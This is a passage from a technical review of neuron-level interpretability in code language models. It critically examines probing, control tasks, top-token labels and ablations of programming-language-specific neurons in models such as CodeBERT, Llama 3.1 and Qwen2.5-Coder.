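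Instead, they compared the neurons that six ranking methods selected, assuming that a neuron is more likely to be informative if several methods select it. The best methods shared more than 60% of their top neurons, and probeless ranking agreed most with the other methods. Antverg and Belinkov likewise found that a ranking by probe weights usually overlapped more with probeless ranking than with a third method.

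This agreement is encouraging, but it is not independent confirmation. As Antverg and Belinkov point out, both methods look for neurons that separate the classes, using the same activations and labels. If every string in the labelled data were short, both could select neurons that respond to short tokens.

There is even less evidence for code models. In the 2023 version of their paper, Sharma and colleagues tried probeless ranking on token tagging and defect detection. It let them discard about the same share of neurons as the other method did, but they did not establish whether the two methods selected the same neurons.

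### Labels from the top tokens

A ranking identifies a neuron by its position, such as "layer 0, neuron 217". To find out what the neuron responds to, researchers usually list the tokens that activate it most strongly. In an English-to-French translation model, for example, Dalvi and colleagues found a neuron whose top ten words were nine names of months and "presidential". They described it as focused on months.

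Sharma and colleagues did the same for code. Their 2023 version covers four models. Three are encoders: CodeBERT, GraphCodeBERT, which also learned from programs' data flow, and UniXCoder, which also learned from their syntax trees. The fourth, CodeGPT-adapted, is a decoder that started as the English-language model GPT-2 and was trained further on Python. Each model has 9,984 neurons.

Python's lexer sorted the tokens into 44 classes, most of them trivial to predict. An equals sign, for example, always belongs to the same class. Sharma and colleagues therefore kept only the NAME, KEYWORD, STRING and NUMBER classes, after a control task showed that the probe was memorising many tokens. They trained the probe on about 20,000 tokens from web development code and tested it on machine learning code, with no token appearing in both sets. Using all the neurons, the probe was 91% accurate for CodeBERT,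 89% for GraphCodeBERT, 84% for CodeGPT and 96% for UniXCoder.

They then ranked the neurons for each class by probe weight and listed the top five tokens for one neuron in each model:

| Model | Neuron | Top five tokens | Proposed label |
|---|---|---|---|
| CodeBERT | layer 0, 217 | `'vlat'`, `'filename'`, `'pm_lat'`, `'flag_entr_ics'`, `'FlagMetals'` | string |
| UniXCoder | layer 1, 256 | `200`, `201`, `100`, `print`, `111` | number |
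| CodeGPT | layer 7, 705 | `optional`, `tuple`, `image_ext`, `except`, `'severity'` | text |
| GraphCodeBERT | layer 8, 389 | `break`, `'r'`, `"r"`, `'a'`, `'wb'` | text |

They also coloured lines of code by the activations of two more CodeBERT neurons: neuron 365 of layer 5 (the name neuron) and neuron 116 of layer 2, which had high activations on numbers and keywords.

The string neuron has the cleanest list, but it is a coordinate of layer 0, so it cannot reflect the surrounding code. It may simply respond to the quotation marks, which a Python lexer includes in a string token. The LSTM cell that stayed on for 230 characters did reflect context, since its value in the middle of a quotation depended on a quotation mark much earlier in the text.

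The number neuron has `print` among its top five tokens. Sharma and colleagues suggest that the neuron may belong to more than one class or that the network may have learned a noisy pattern. The other four tokens are all three-digit numbers, so "number" may also be too broad a label. The label for the GraphCodeBERT neuron may be too broad as well. Sharma and colleagues suggest that it is a text neuron, or that it wrongly responds to `break`. But its tokens `'r'`, `'a'` and `'wb'` are Python's codes for opening a file for reading, appending or writing. The neuron could not have been labeled as responding to file modes because that was not one of the four available classes.

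"Text" is the weakest label. Sharma and colleagues use it for neurons whose top tokens span names, keywords and strings. They suggest that CodeGPT may have such a neuron because it started as a model of English, but acknowledge that it could also be noise. The scheme has only four classes, so "text" just means "everything except numbers". If the classes were equally common and the top five tokens were random, the five would include no numbers 24% of the time (0.75⁵). All five would be strings in only one neuron in 1,024, so such a list is much better evidence, although a model with 9,984 neurons would still have about ten by chance. Ranking by probe weight first makes a coincidence less likely, but five tokens per neuron is a small sample.

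### What the 2024 version adds

The February 2024 version is almost a new study. Sharma and colleagues increased the number of models to seven, adding BERT and RoBERTa, which were trained on English text, and a CodeGPT trained on Java. They also added a fourth task, clone detection. Token tagging now uses Java code and six classes: identifiers, keywords, strings, numbers, types such as `int`, and modifiers such as `private`.

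None of the 2023 neurons reappear in Sharma and colleagues' new table. They call neuron 519 of layer 5 in the Python version of CodeGPT the cleanest example they found of a neuron with a single meaning. Its top tokens are `79`, `104`, `78`, `118` and `99`. The other four neurons in the table respond to more than one kind of token. For example, the top tokens of neuron 246 in layer 5 of GraphCodeBERT are `boolean`, `CUSTOM`, `static`, `"default"` and `"gzip"`, which belong to four different classes. In CodeBERT, neuron 717 of layer 7 responds mainly to strings but also to a parenthesis.

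When the probe used all neurons, its accuracy on the Java classes was 85.9% for RoBERTa, which was never trained specifically on code, and 88.6% for CodeBERT. RoBERTa probably comes this close because digits, quotation marks and capital letters reveal most of the classes. A number neuron in a code model may therefore reflect the spelling of tokens rather than anything specific to programming.

Hu (2024), in *Redundancy and concept analysis for code models on the token tagging task*, also reports number, string and text neurons in the same seven models. This isn't an independent replication, because Hu is one of the other paper's four authors.

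In the 2024 abstract, Sharma and colleagues also promise "higher-level concepts" for tasks that concern a whole snippet: defect detection, clone detection and code search. For these tasks, the probe uses a single marker token that represents the snippet. The researchers report which layers the probe needs and how much accuracy it loses when they group neurons with similar activations and keep one from each group. They do not name any neuron that corresponds to a higher-level concept.

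For clone detection, the probe needed nearly all the layers, which fits the common view that later layers hold more task-specific information. But for code search, a probe using only GraphCodeBERT's embeddings and layer 1 was as accurate as one using the full model. Sharma and colleagues suggest that some models learn high-level concepts early or rely on general features for this task.

The code search result is weak evidence, however. The probe had to decide whether a description fits a piece of code, and its accuracy with all neurons ranged from 46.5% to 54.1% across the seven models. If the two answers are about equally common, this is no better than guessing, and the layers that preserve this accuracy need not contain any concept. The results on similar neurons are more informative for clone detection, where the probe worked reasonably well. For several models, it needed many neurons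 with similar activations, which suggests that the information was spread among them. Still, no result in either version connects a property such as a missing bounds check to a neuron.

### When the match is not one to one

A list of a neuron's top tokens can show that it responds to the wrong things, but not what it misses. In the coloured code of the 2023 version, `0` and `1` were not highlighted for the neuron for numbers and keywords, and `bbox`, `label` and `np` were not highlighted for the name neuron. Missing `0` and `1` would matter in practice because these numbers often appear in the loops and comparisons where programmers make off-by-one errors.

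Suppose a test set contains 1,000 names, and a neuron is active on 300 of them and on 20 other tokens. Its precision is 94%, since nearly all the tokens that activate it are names, but its recall is only 30%. Its top five tokens would probably all be names. One method that Fan and colleagues compared accounts for both kinds of error by dividing the number of names that activate the neuron (300) by the number of tokens that are names or activate it (1,020), which gives a score of 0.29. Sharma and colleagues report no precision, recall or combined score for the neurons they named.

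They suggest that some tokens are missed because several neurons share a class. This often happens in models of text. Dalvi and colleagues counted the neurons that made up the top 25% of the weight mass for each property. They found only a couple for months of the year, but several dozen each for nouns, verbs and adjectives. If names in code are also shared among several neurons, a trace has to link the feature to the whole group. Setting only neuron 365 to zero would then not show whether a vulnerability detector ignores names.

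Neuron 365 may also miss some names because it follows a narrower feature than its label suggests. If several neurons share the class, others should be active on the names that neuron 365 misses, and the neurons together should cover nearly all names. If the label is too broad, the names that activate neuron 365 should have something else in common. Sharma and colleagues do not test either prediction.

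Conversely, a single neuron can respond to several features. When the CodeGPT text neuron has a high value, the token might be a name, a keyword or a string, and ablating the neuron could not distinguish between the three.

Neuron 47 of layer 0 in CodeBERT, a subtler example from the 2024 version, takes negative values on identifiers and positive values on numbers. Sharma and colleagues describe it as responsible for multiple concepts, but because the values for the two classes have opposite signs, it could also encode a single contrast between them. Setting it to zero would then remove the contrast rather than either class. A ranking by absolute weight would include the neuron for both labels, while a list of its highest activations would show only the numbers.

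More than one group of neurons may predict the same property of code. The 2024 version reports several different sets of neurons that predict the classes about as well as all 9,984 together. Two researchers could therefore trace strings to different groups and both be right that their group predicts strings. The model might use one group, both or neither. In translation and language models, for instance, Sajjad and colleagues note that neurons matched to linguistic concepts affected performance less than neurons ranked without reference to any concept.

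## When is a match between a neuron and a code feature misleading?

Linguistic Correlation Analysis ranks neurons by a probe's weights, so any shortcut the probe learns affects the ranking. Suppose a probe classifies tokens as operators, names, strings and so on. Every `=` has the same label in the training and test data, so the probe can label it correctly every time just by recognising the character, even if the model represents nothing about assignment. A neuron that separates `=` from other characters may then get a large weight and look like an assignment neuron.

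Source code is repetitive. A given bracket or operator always has the same class, and common names recur across files. Sharma and colleagues point out that popular GitHub projects follow similar naming conventions, which produce near-duplicates such as `ip` and `ip_address`. Developers also copy code between repositories, so a function in the test data may have an exact copy in the training data.

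### Control tasks

Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, proposed a way to measure how much a probe can achieve by memorising words. They assign each distinct word a random label and use that label wherever the word occurs. For code, the labels might look like this:

| Token | Real label | Control label |
|---|---|---|
| `=` | operator | string |
| `count` | name | number |
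| `return` | keyword | name |
| `'id'` | string | number |

Each distinct token is given an arbitrary control label. For example, every `count` in the data is labeled "number". A second probe can learn these labels only by memorizing the one for each token. Selectivity is the first probe's accuracy on the real labels minus the second probe's accuracy on the control labels. If these are 95% and 70%, the selectivity is 25 points.

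The second probe can only be right about a new token by luck. *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* makes this precise with a lookup table that has no learned weights at all. For a word in the training data, the table returns the label it had there. For any other word, it returns the most frequent label. *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) gives its accuracy as

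accuracy = 1 − (share of test tokens that are new) × (share of test tokens without the most frequent label)

If a tenth of the test tokens are new and the most frequent label covers 40% of them, the table is right 94% of the time (1 − 0.1 × 0.6). If all the test tokens are new, it is right only 40% of the time.

Selectivity, the difference between a probe's accuracy on the real task and on the control task, depends heavily on the type of probe. Hewitt and Liang predicted English parts of speech from the activations of ELMo, a recurrent language model. A linear probe was 97.2% accurate on the real task and 71.2% on the control task, a selectivity of 26.0. A probe with one hidden layer was 97.3% accurate on the real task but 92.8% on the control task, a selectivity of only 4.5. Hewitt and Liang found that linear probes were the most selective, and that shrinking the hidden layer to ten units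 or using less training data also increased selectivity. Dropout, the most common way to regularize a probe, did not reliably increase it.

Selectivity also depends on the activations. A linear probe on ELMo's second layer was slightly less accurate than one on the first (96.6% against 97.2%) but more selective (31.4 against 26.0). Hewitt and Liang suggest that a word's identity is easier to read from the first layer. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) found that control accuracy dropped substantially for all three of its probing methods when a random model replaced the trained one. A difference in selectivity between two code models could come from the models, even if the probes are identical.

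### The test on CodeBERT

Sharma and colleagues applied control tasks to code models. They ran the test first on all 44 of the Python lexer's classes, then on filtered data with four classes and no tokens shared between the training and test sets. Taking the training and test code from different fields also reduced near-duplicate names. The 2024 version repeats the filtered test with six classes of Java tokens.

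| Model | Data | Real accuracy | Control accuracy | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CodeBERT | Python, 44 classes | 0.99 | 0.77 | 0.22 |
| CodeBERT | Python, 4 classes | 0.91 | 0.23 | 0.68 |
| CodeBERT | Java, 6 classes | 0.86 | 0.15 | 0.71 |
| GraphCodeBERT | Python, 44 classes | 0.99 | 0.78 | 0.21 |
| GraphCodeBERT | Python, 4 classes | 0.89 | 0.35 | 0.54 |
| GraphCodeBERT | Java, 6 classes | 0.88 | 0.16 | 0.72 |

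Sharma and colleagues report a selectivity of 0.64 for GraphCodeBERT on four classes, but 0.89 minus 0.35 is 0.54. The 2024 version doesn't show which number is wrong, because it has Java results in that row. Its rows for unfiltered data are identical to those of 2023, even though the table's title now refers to Java, so Sharma and colleagues may have carried over the Python results.

On the unfiltered data, a control accuracy of 0.77 means a probe could get most tokens right by memorisation alone. An accuracy of 0.99 is therefore weak evidence that CodeBERT represents token classes.

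The higher selectivity after filtering is less informative than it seems. Once the training and test sets share no tokens, a control probe can only guess. Guessing is right 25% of the time with four equally common labels and 17% of the time with six. Most of the filtered control accuracies are close to these values. GraphCodeBERT's 0.35 is higher, perhaps because the labels were not equally common. The control probe may have memorised as much of its training data as before, but this no longer helps it on the test. The real accuracy on unseen tokens is more informative, and it is still high at 0.91.

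*From Early Encoding to Late Suppression* (2026), a study of how language models count characters, uses the same remedy. Its probe is a single linear layer, trained and tested on separate words, so memorising the training words doesn't help on the test.

Separating the vocabularies still leaves clues from spelling. The probe may not have encountered the string `'vlat'` before, but it can recognise the quotation marks. CodeBERT's tokenizer splits unfamiliar tokens into pieces, and the same pieces can occur in both sets. A probe can then learn that a quotation mark means "string", which is the same kind of shortcut as recognising `=`. Masking the name tokens, another remedy Sharma and colleagues suggest, would address this because the probe would have to infer their class from the surrounding code.

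Filtering also limits which neurons researchers can find. Once the filter removes all brackets and operators from the data, no ranking can identify a bracket neuron. Sharma and colleagues acknowledge that losing so many tokens is a limitation of the method.

### Twenty-nine neurons out of 9,984

Sharma and colleagues also looked for a "minimal neuron set", the smallest set of neurons that lets a probe do about as well as it does with all of them. They combined three methods:

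1. Layer selection trains a probe on layer 0, another on layers 0 and 1, and so on. It keeps the fewest layers that give an accuracy within a chosen margin of the full probe's.
2. Correlation clustering groups neurons with similar activations and keeps one neuron from each group, chosen at random. The distance between neurons x and y is 1 − |corr(x, y)|, and a threshold between 0 and 1 determines how far apart the members of a group can be.
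3. Linguistic Correlation Analysis ranks the remaining neurons, and the researchers keep the top ones.

For CodeBERT on the four Python classes, the first step kept only the 1,536 neurons in layers 0 and 1. Clustering lowered the accuracy, so the procedure skipped it. The final set had 29 neurons, and a probe trained on them was 94.18% accurate, compared with 91.46% for a probe trained on all 9,984. The final sets for CodeGPT, GraphCodeBERT and UniXCoder had 9, 49 and 199 neurons, respectively.

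All the neurons in the GraphCodeBERT and UniXCoder sets belong to layer 0, so these probes had no information about the surrounding code. The UniXCoder probe still reached 99.03%, which suggests that a token's spelling is nearly enough for this task.

Sharma and colleagues show that the values of 29 neurons are enough to tell the four classes apart. They present this result under the heading "Neural models rely on very few neurons to make predictions", a claim their experiment doesn't test. The probe is a separate classifier that they trained on labelled tokens, and they restricted only the probe to 29 neurons. CodeBERT computed the values of those neurons with its whole network intact. CodeBERT also doesn't output token classes, so the probe's accuracy doesn't measure CodeBERT's own performance. To learn which neurons CodeBERT relies on, researchers would have to switch some of them off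 and observe its output.

The probe's accuracy rose when it received fewer neurons as input. Sharma and colleagues suggest that the discarded neurons contained noise, but overfitting is another possible reason. With four classes, a probe on 9,984 neurons has about 40,000 weights to fit to 20,004 training tokens, while a probe on 29 neurons has only 116 weights.

CodeBERT's accuracy gain from using fewer neurons is itself uncertain. In the clustering experiment, GraphCodeBERT's best result came from removing no neurons. The table lists 98.21% accuracy for that result and 89.29% for the baseline, although both probes used the same 9,984 neurons. Something else must have differed between the two runs, and its effect was more than three times as large as CodeBERT's gain.

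The results for code search are even weaker. The claim that over 95% of neurons are redundant, which Sharma repeats in the later thesis, includes this task, but the probe did no better than guessing even with all the neurons. Its accuracy ranged from 46.5% to 54.1%, and random guessing on the 604 test items would score between 46% and 54% about 95% of the time. A probe on 399 CodeBERT neurons kept nearly all of the original accuracy (53.81% against 54.14%), but guessing would average 50%. Researchers should check that the full probe clearly beats guessing before they remove any neurons.

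### Several sets that work equally well

If only one small set of neurons predicted token classes, it would be reasonable to name its members. But in the Java experiments of Sharma and colleagues, probes on four different sets of CodeBERT neurons were about as accurate as a probe on the whole network:

| Selection method | Neurons | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| None | 9,984 | 88.63% |
| Ranking by probe weight | 409 | 87.01% |
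| Correlation clustering | 7,045 | 87.79% |
| Layer selection (layers 0–2) | 2,304 | 88.58% |
| All three | 299 | 90.05% |

Whether a neuron appears in one of these sets therefore depends partly on the selection method. It also depends on the task, since the combined method selected 29 CodeBERT neurons for the Python classes and 299 for the Java classes.

The word "minimal" is also misleading, because the selected set of neurons may not be the smallest that works. For BERT, the combined method selected 299 neurons and reached 78.28% accuracy, while clustering alone selected 116 and reached 83.82%. Antverg and Belinkov note that finding the best subset is NP-hard, so researchers have to approximate it for a network of this size.

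Clustering can make a match misleading because the method keeps one neuron from each group at random. Suppose neurons A and B both activate strongly on strings and have a correlation of 0.95. The distance between them is 1 − 0.95 = 0.05, so the method puts them in the same group. If it keeps A, then A may be labeled "the string neuron" even if the model's later layers use only B.

The absolute value in the distance formula causes a further problem. A correlation of −0.95 also gives a distance of 0.05, but B then has its *lowest* values on strings. A list of top tokens would suggest that the group represents strings if A is kept, and something else if B is kept. Labelling the whole group would avoid both problems, as long as researchers also recorded the sign of each neuron's response.

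### A good probe with a bad ranking

Antverg and Belinkov warn that a probe's accuracy on the top-ranked neurons reflects both the quality of the ranking and the quality of the probe.

To separate them, they used a linear probe and a Gaussian probe, which models the activations in each class as a bell-shaped distribution. Each probe produced a ranking, and probeless ranking supplied a third. They tested both probes with all three rankings, with the same rankings reversed, and with a random one. The tests covered 156 combinations of language, grammatical property (such as tense or gender) and layer in a multilingual version of BERT.

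A probe's accuracy does not reliably reflect the quality of its neuron ranking. Probes with good rankings always beat probes with bad ones in slightly under half of the cases. In some of the others, the Gaussian probe was more accurate with random or even reversed rankings than the linear probe was with its own best neurons. In the rest, the Gaussian probe did so badly that the linear probe beat it even when the linear probe used the wrong neurons.

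Memorisation explains part of this. The Gaussian probe was less selective than the linear one, so it could often predict the label by recognising the word. This helped most with parts of speech, where words such as pronouns and determiners have predictable labels. Keywords and operators in code also have predictable labels.

Antverg and Belinkov recommend scoring each ranking with at least one probe that wasn't used to produce it, including random and reversed rankings for comparison, and reporting selectivity. When they compared rankings using the same probe, the top-ranked neurons usually did best and the reversed ranking worst, as expected. The rankings therefore contained real information, but comparing accuracies across different probes was an unreliable way to measure it.

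Sharma and colleagues mention this warning among the threats to their study's validity. In 2023, they took one of the recommended steps by testing probeless ranking with their linear probe. But their tables compare the selected neurons with the whole network, not with random sets of the same size. Fan and colleagues showed that random neurons can also do fairly well, so the 94.18% for 29 CodeBERT neurons could be due more to the ease of the task than to the ranking.

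### What a list of top tokens leaves out

*Evaluating Neuron Explanations* (Oikarinen, Yan and Weng, 2025) shows why a list of top tokens cannot rule out a label that is too broad. For example, a neuron might be active on `'r'`, `'wb'` and `'a'` but inactive on `'utf-8'`, `'name'` and `return`. The table gives two scores for each of four possible labels. The first is the share of active tokens that fit the label. The second is intersection over union (IoU), the combined score from Fan and colleagues' comparison. It is the number of tokens that are active and fit the label, divided by the number that are active, fit the label, or both.

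| Label | Share of active tokens that fit | IoU |
|---|---|---|
| the token `'r'` | 0.33 | 0.33 |
| file mode | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| string | 1.00 | 0.60 |
| string or keyword | 1.00 | 0.50 |

Judging a neuron by its top tokens amounts to using the first score, which can't distinguish the correct label from the two broader ones. The IoU distinguishes them because it also counts the strings and keywords that don't activate the neuron.

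Oikarinen and colleagues turned this idea into two tests for any such score. In the extra-labels test, they take a neuron's correct label and mark random additional inputs as fitting it, until the number that fit has doubled. In the missing-labels test, they unmark a random half of the inputs that fit. A reliable score should fall in both cases. When they applied the tests to neurons in image and language models, the score that uses only the top activations did not fall for any neuron in the extra-labels test.

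Of the 18 scores that Oikarinen and colleagues examined, only correlation, cosine similarity, F1, IoU and AUPRC (the area under the precision-recall curve) passed both tests. Accuracy failed both because most inputs neither fit the label nor activate the neuron, and these easy cases dominate the result. Probeless ranking is based on the difference between average activations, which often did not fall when half the labels were missing. This difference may be useful for ranking neurons, but it is a poor way to choose between a label and a narrower one.

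For token classes, the better scores would take almost no effort to compute, because a lexer labels every token automatically, but a property such as "this function lacks a bounds check" may need human judgement. Oikarinen, Yan and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Crowd-Sourced Evaluation of Neuron Explanations*, estimate that having people label a whole image dataset to check one description of one neuron would cost about $600. They reduced the labelling about thirtyfold by showing people mostly the images likely to affect the correlation, then reweighting the answers to correct for the uneven sample. They tested this only on vision models, but the statistics would be the same for code.

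A list of top activations also depends on the dataset. In *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT*, Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues (2021) listed the sentences that most strongly activated neuron 221 in BERT's last layer. The top sentences from a set of Quora questions were about the meanings of songs. Those from a set of Wikipedia passages described historical events and began with a date. Those from a set of novels described people taking objects out of pockets and bags. Any one of these lists alone would have suggested a clear label. On average, the researchers found 2.5 distinct patterns per neuron across four datasets.

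They attribute this partly to the datasets, which occupy different regions of BERT's activation space. Similar sentences also lie close together in that space, so the most extreme sentences in almost any direction tend to share something. Two annotators both found a pattern in 80% of the lists of such sentences for single neurons and in 82% of the lists for random directions, which mix all the coordinates, compared with 14% for sentences chosen at random. A pattern in a neuron's list is therefore little evidence that the neuron is special.

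Bolukbasi and colleagues recommend testing every label on several datasets. For a code model, these could be projects from different fields or programs in different languages. For example, CodeBERT's string neuron should also respond to strings in Java, which are written with double quotation marks. If it responded only to single quotation marks, the label "string neuron" would be wrong.

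## What happens when the matched neurons are switched off?

To find out whether a model uses the neurons matched to a code feature, researchers set those neurons' activations to zero and measure how much worse the model performs. In code models, they have done this mainly for programming language. This feature is coarse, but every file has a reliable label, and the test has a built-in comparison, since switching off "Python neurons" should worsen the model's performance on Python but not on Go.

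### Neurons for eleven programming languages

Kargaran and colleagues looked for such neurons in CodeLlama 7B and Llama 3.1 8B. They ran both models on up to 50,000 files in each of eleven programming languages and on English Wikipedia articles.

They selected neurons with LAPE (language activation probability entropy), a score that Tang and colleagues introduced in 2024 for natural languages. For each neuron (here an MLP unit), it starts from p(z), the share of tokens in language z on which the neuron is active, meaning above zero. Dividing each p(z) by their sum gives shares p′(z) that add up to 1, and the score is the entropy of these shares:

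LAPE = −Σ p′(z) log p′(z)

Suppose there are five languages. Neuron A is active on 60% of Python tokens and 10% of tokens in each of the other four, so its LAPE score is 1.23. Neuron B is active on 60% of tokens in all five, which gives the maximum score of 1.61. A low score means the activity is concentrated in one or two languages, so LAPE would pick neuron A.

The method selects a neuron only if it is active on more than about 55% of the tokens in at least one language (53% for CodeLlama) and its score is among the lowest 1%. These cut-offs select very different numbers of neurons for different languages, so Kargaran and colleagues took the same number for each. They used about 400 neurons per language, which is fewer than one in a thousand of Llama 3.1's MLP units.

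They then set each language's neurons to zero and measured the change in perplexity, which is the exponential of the model's average loss per token. These are some of the results for Llama 3.1:

| Neurons set to zero | Rise in perplexity for that language | Largest rise for another language |
|---|---|---|
| Go | 1.00 | 0.16 (Rust) |
| PHP | 0.64 | 0.26 (Python) |
| JavaScript | 0.46 | 0.08 (PHP) |
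| Python | 0.40 | 0.21 (Ruby) |
| Rust | 0.35 | 0.27 (Go) |
| C++ | 0.23 | 0.32 (C) |
| C# | 0.17 | 0.11 (Go) |
| Java | 0.07 | 0.09 (JavaScript) |

At this setting, switching off the C++ neurons affects C more than C++, and switching off the Rust neurons harms Go almost as much as it harms Rust. Kargaran and colleagues describe the effects on other languages as negligible, which is fair for the Go and JavaScript neurons but not for the C++ and Rust ones.

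In Llama 3.1, switching off more neurons usually widened the gap between the target language and the others, though less so for C#, Java, C++ and HTML. In CodeLlama, the effects were small for every programming language, and switching off more than 12,500 neurons sometimes harmed the other languages more than the target. Only the English neurons had a clearly larger effect on their own language.

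### Why Java and C# resist separation

Kargaran and colleagues link this to how similarly the model represents the languages. They took 581 code snippets, each written in seven languages, and calculated how often a snippet's vector was closer to its translation's vector than to any other snippet's. In Llama 3.1, C# and Java had the highest scores overall. If the model processes Java much as it processes C#, C++ and JavaScript, it may have few neurons that serve Java alone.

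The numbers may also be small because the changes in perplexity are absolute. A 5% rise is 0.1 for a language with a perplexity of 2 but 0.4 for one with a perplexity of 8. None of the twelve sets of neurons raised Java's perplexity by more than 0.07 when switched off, even those that did considerable damage elsewhere. If Java code is easy to predict, its rises will look small even when the relative damage is the same. Dividing each change by the starting perplexity would show how much this matters.

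The location of the neurons may explain why the two models differ. Most of the selected neurons are in layers 0–4, with a smaller group in layers 18–22. Those specific to one programming language are mostly in layers 29–31, just before the output, and Llama 3.1 has more of them than CodeLlama. Kargaran and colleagues suggest that these late neurons help turn a shared representation into tokens of a particular language. They suspect that CodeLlama shares more neurons between languages because its developers started from Llama 2 and trained it mainly on code, but they have not tested this on other models.

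### Adding the gradient

Yin and colleagues also tried LAPE on Llama 3.1 8B, with five languages. They measured whether the model could still write working programs, rather than its perplexity. The model wrote three solutions to each problem in HumanEval-X, and its pass@3 score is the share of problems for which at least one solution passed all the unit tests.

The neurons' language labels did not predict which language would be harmed most. Switching off the Java neurons did not harm performance on Java. Switching off the 2,752 Python neurons lowered performance on Python by 7.7% and on JavaScript by 36.4%. Yin and colleagues argue that entropy works poorly for code because languages share many names, operators, and constructs such as `for` and `while`.

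Their alternative, the Programming Language Specialization (PLS) score, also takes into account how strongly the neuron affects the model's predictions:

PLS(n, L) = average over code s in language L of |aₙ(s)| · |∂loss(s)/∂aₙ(s)|

Here aₙ(s) is the activation of neuron n on code sample s. The product is the usual attribution estimate of the neuron's effect. The selection has three steps:

1. Discard neurons whose score is below a threshold in every language.
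2. Keep a neuron only if its highest score is at least 1.5 times its second highest.
3. Rank the remaining neurons by their highest score, take the top 1%, and assign each to the language where it scores highest.

Neuron B, which LAPE rejected, can pass this test. Suppose its activation is 2.0 in every file, and the gradient is the same for all files in a language:

| Language | Activation | Gradient (absolute) | PLS |
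|---|---|---|---|
| Python | 2.0 | 0.030 | 0.060 |
| JavaScript | 2.0 | 0.018 | 0.036 |
| Java | 2.0 | 0.004 | 0.008 |
| C++ | 2.0 | 0.004 | 0.008 |
| Go | 2.0 | 0.003 | 0.006 |

Neuron B passes the first step if the threshold is 0.02. It passes the second because its Python score is 1.67 times its JavaScript score. If 0.060 is high enough for the top 1%, it is classified as a Python neuron. If its JavaScript gradient were 0.021, the ratio would be 1.43 and the neuron would be excluded.

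Neuron B is equally active in all five languages, so its activation doesn't indicate which language the code is in. It is a "Python neuron" only in the sense that Python predictions are more sensitive to it. Its estimated effect on JavaScript is 60% of its effect on Python, and the 1.5-fold rule allows up to 67%. Switching off a set of such neurons could therefore seriously harm predictions in a second language.

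The score also treats a neuron that worsens the model's predictions the same as one that improves them by the same amount, since both values are absolute. The last step compares raw scores across languages, so a language that produces higher scores gets more neurons. In Llama, Yin and colleagues found 4,656 neurons for Python and 315 for Go.

### The ablations on HumanEval-X

Yin and colleagues set each group of neurons to zero while the model wrote its solutions, and compared the results with those for an equal number of random neurons. The table shows pass@3 for the language that each group belongs to:

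| Model | Language | Neurons | No ablation | PLS neurons off | Random neurons off |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | C++ | 2,290 | 47.56% | 6.71% | 31.10% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Java | 1,008 | 49.39% | 27.44% | 51.22% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Python | 4,656 | 46.34% | 7.93% | 37.80% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Go | 315 | 34.76% | 4.27% | 32.93% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | JavaScript | 1,148 | 40.85% | 23.17% | 40.24% |
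| Qwen2.5-Coder-32B | C++ | 1,931 | 79.27% | 40.24% | 73.17% |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-32B | Java | 1,809 | 76.83% | 40.24% | 71.95% |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-32B | Python | 9,400 | 76.83% | 43.90% | 54.88% |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-32B | Go | 6,110 | 71.34% | 4.27% | 57.98% |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-32B | JavaScript | 1,463 | 98.17% | 79.87% | 94.51% |

In every row, removing the PLS neurons lowered the score more than removing random ones. It also lowered the score far more than removing the LAPE neurons, which left Llama's Python score at 42.77%. The Python comparison is uneven because the PLS set has about 1,900 more neurons than the LAPE set. For C++, the PLS set is smaller than the LAPE set, but removing it still lowered the score by 85.9%, compared with 3.6% for LAPE.

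The Go result is the clearest. With its 315 Go neurons (0.023% of the total) switched off, Llama solved 7 Go problems instead of 57. Its Java score did not change, and its Python score fell only from 46.34% to 44.51%.

Llama's Python neurons are much less specific. Switching them off also lowered the JavaScript score from 40.85% to 9.15%, a fall of 77.6%, while switching off the same number of random neurons lowered it only to 37.20%, so they could almost as well be labelled JavaScript neurons. In Qwen, switching off 9,400 Python neurons lowered the Python score by 42.9% and the JavaScript score by only 1.2%. Yin and colleagues conclude that the two models encode these languages in fundamentally different ways, perhaps because of their architecture or training data. The 1.5-fold rule may also contribute to the difference, if many of Llama's Python neurons only just passed it and most of Qwen's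 passed it easily.

### Sampling error and random neurons

HumanEval-X has 164 problems per language, so each problem is worth 0.61 points. If p is the share of problems solved, its standard error is

√(p(1 − p) / 164)

Llama's Python score of 46.34% has a standard error of 3.9 points. If the two runs are treated as independent, the difference between 46.34% and 7.93% has a standard error of about 4.4 points, so the 38-point fall is far too large to be due to sampling error. The same is true of the Go result.

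Other differences are less certain. Switching off Qwen's Python neurons left its Python score at 43.90%, while switching off random neurons left it at 54.88%. The 11-point gap is only about twice its standard error of 5.5. When Yin and colleagues switched off Llama's Java neurons, its JavaScript score rose by 11.9%, but that is only eight more problems, well within the range of chance. Comparing which individual problems each version solved would be more precise than comparing totals.

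The LAPE score of 42.77% is also slightly odd, because it would mean that the model solved 70.1 of the 164 problems. Reducing the starting score of 46.34% by the rounded change of 7.7% gives 42.77%, so Yin and colleagues may have calculated the score from that percentage change rather than from the number of problems solved. The discrepancy is too small to affect the comparison with PLS.

A larger problem is that switching off random neurons sometimes did a lot of damage. In Llama, switching off 2,290 random neurons lowered performance on C++ by 34.6% and on JavaScript by 38.8%. But switching off twice as many, to match the number of Python neurons, lowered performance on JavaScript by only 8.9%, so the damage seems to depend heavily on which random neurons are chosen.

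Yin and colleagues identified 12,087 "language-agnostic" neurons in Llama, and switching them all off reduced the score in every language to zero. A random set of 2,290 neurons would contain about 20 of them. Switching off a random set that happened to include more of them, or more important ones, could lower scores much more. The random scores for Llama in the table all correspond to whole numbers of solved problems, as they would if only one random set was used per language. An average over several sets would usually fall between whole numbers.

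*Where Fake Citations Are Made* (2026), a study of neurons associated with invented references, repeats its random control five times. It also amplifies the selected neurons to see whether errors become more frequent, and has the model always choose the most likely token so that random sampling can't affect the comparison. All three measures would be easy to adopt in studies of code models.

Even many random sets would not be an ideal control, because PLS selects neurons with large activations and gradients, and switching those off disturbs the model more than switching off typical neurons does. The off-target results provide a better comparison, using neurons with equally high scores for a different language. In Qwen, for example, switching off the 6,110 Go neurons reduced Go to 4.27% but left Python at 71.34%, higher than the 67.07% with random neurons. It is hard to explain such selective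 damage by the size of the disturbance alone.

### Zero or the average?

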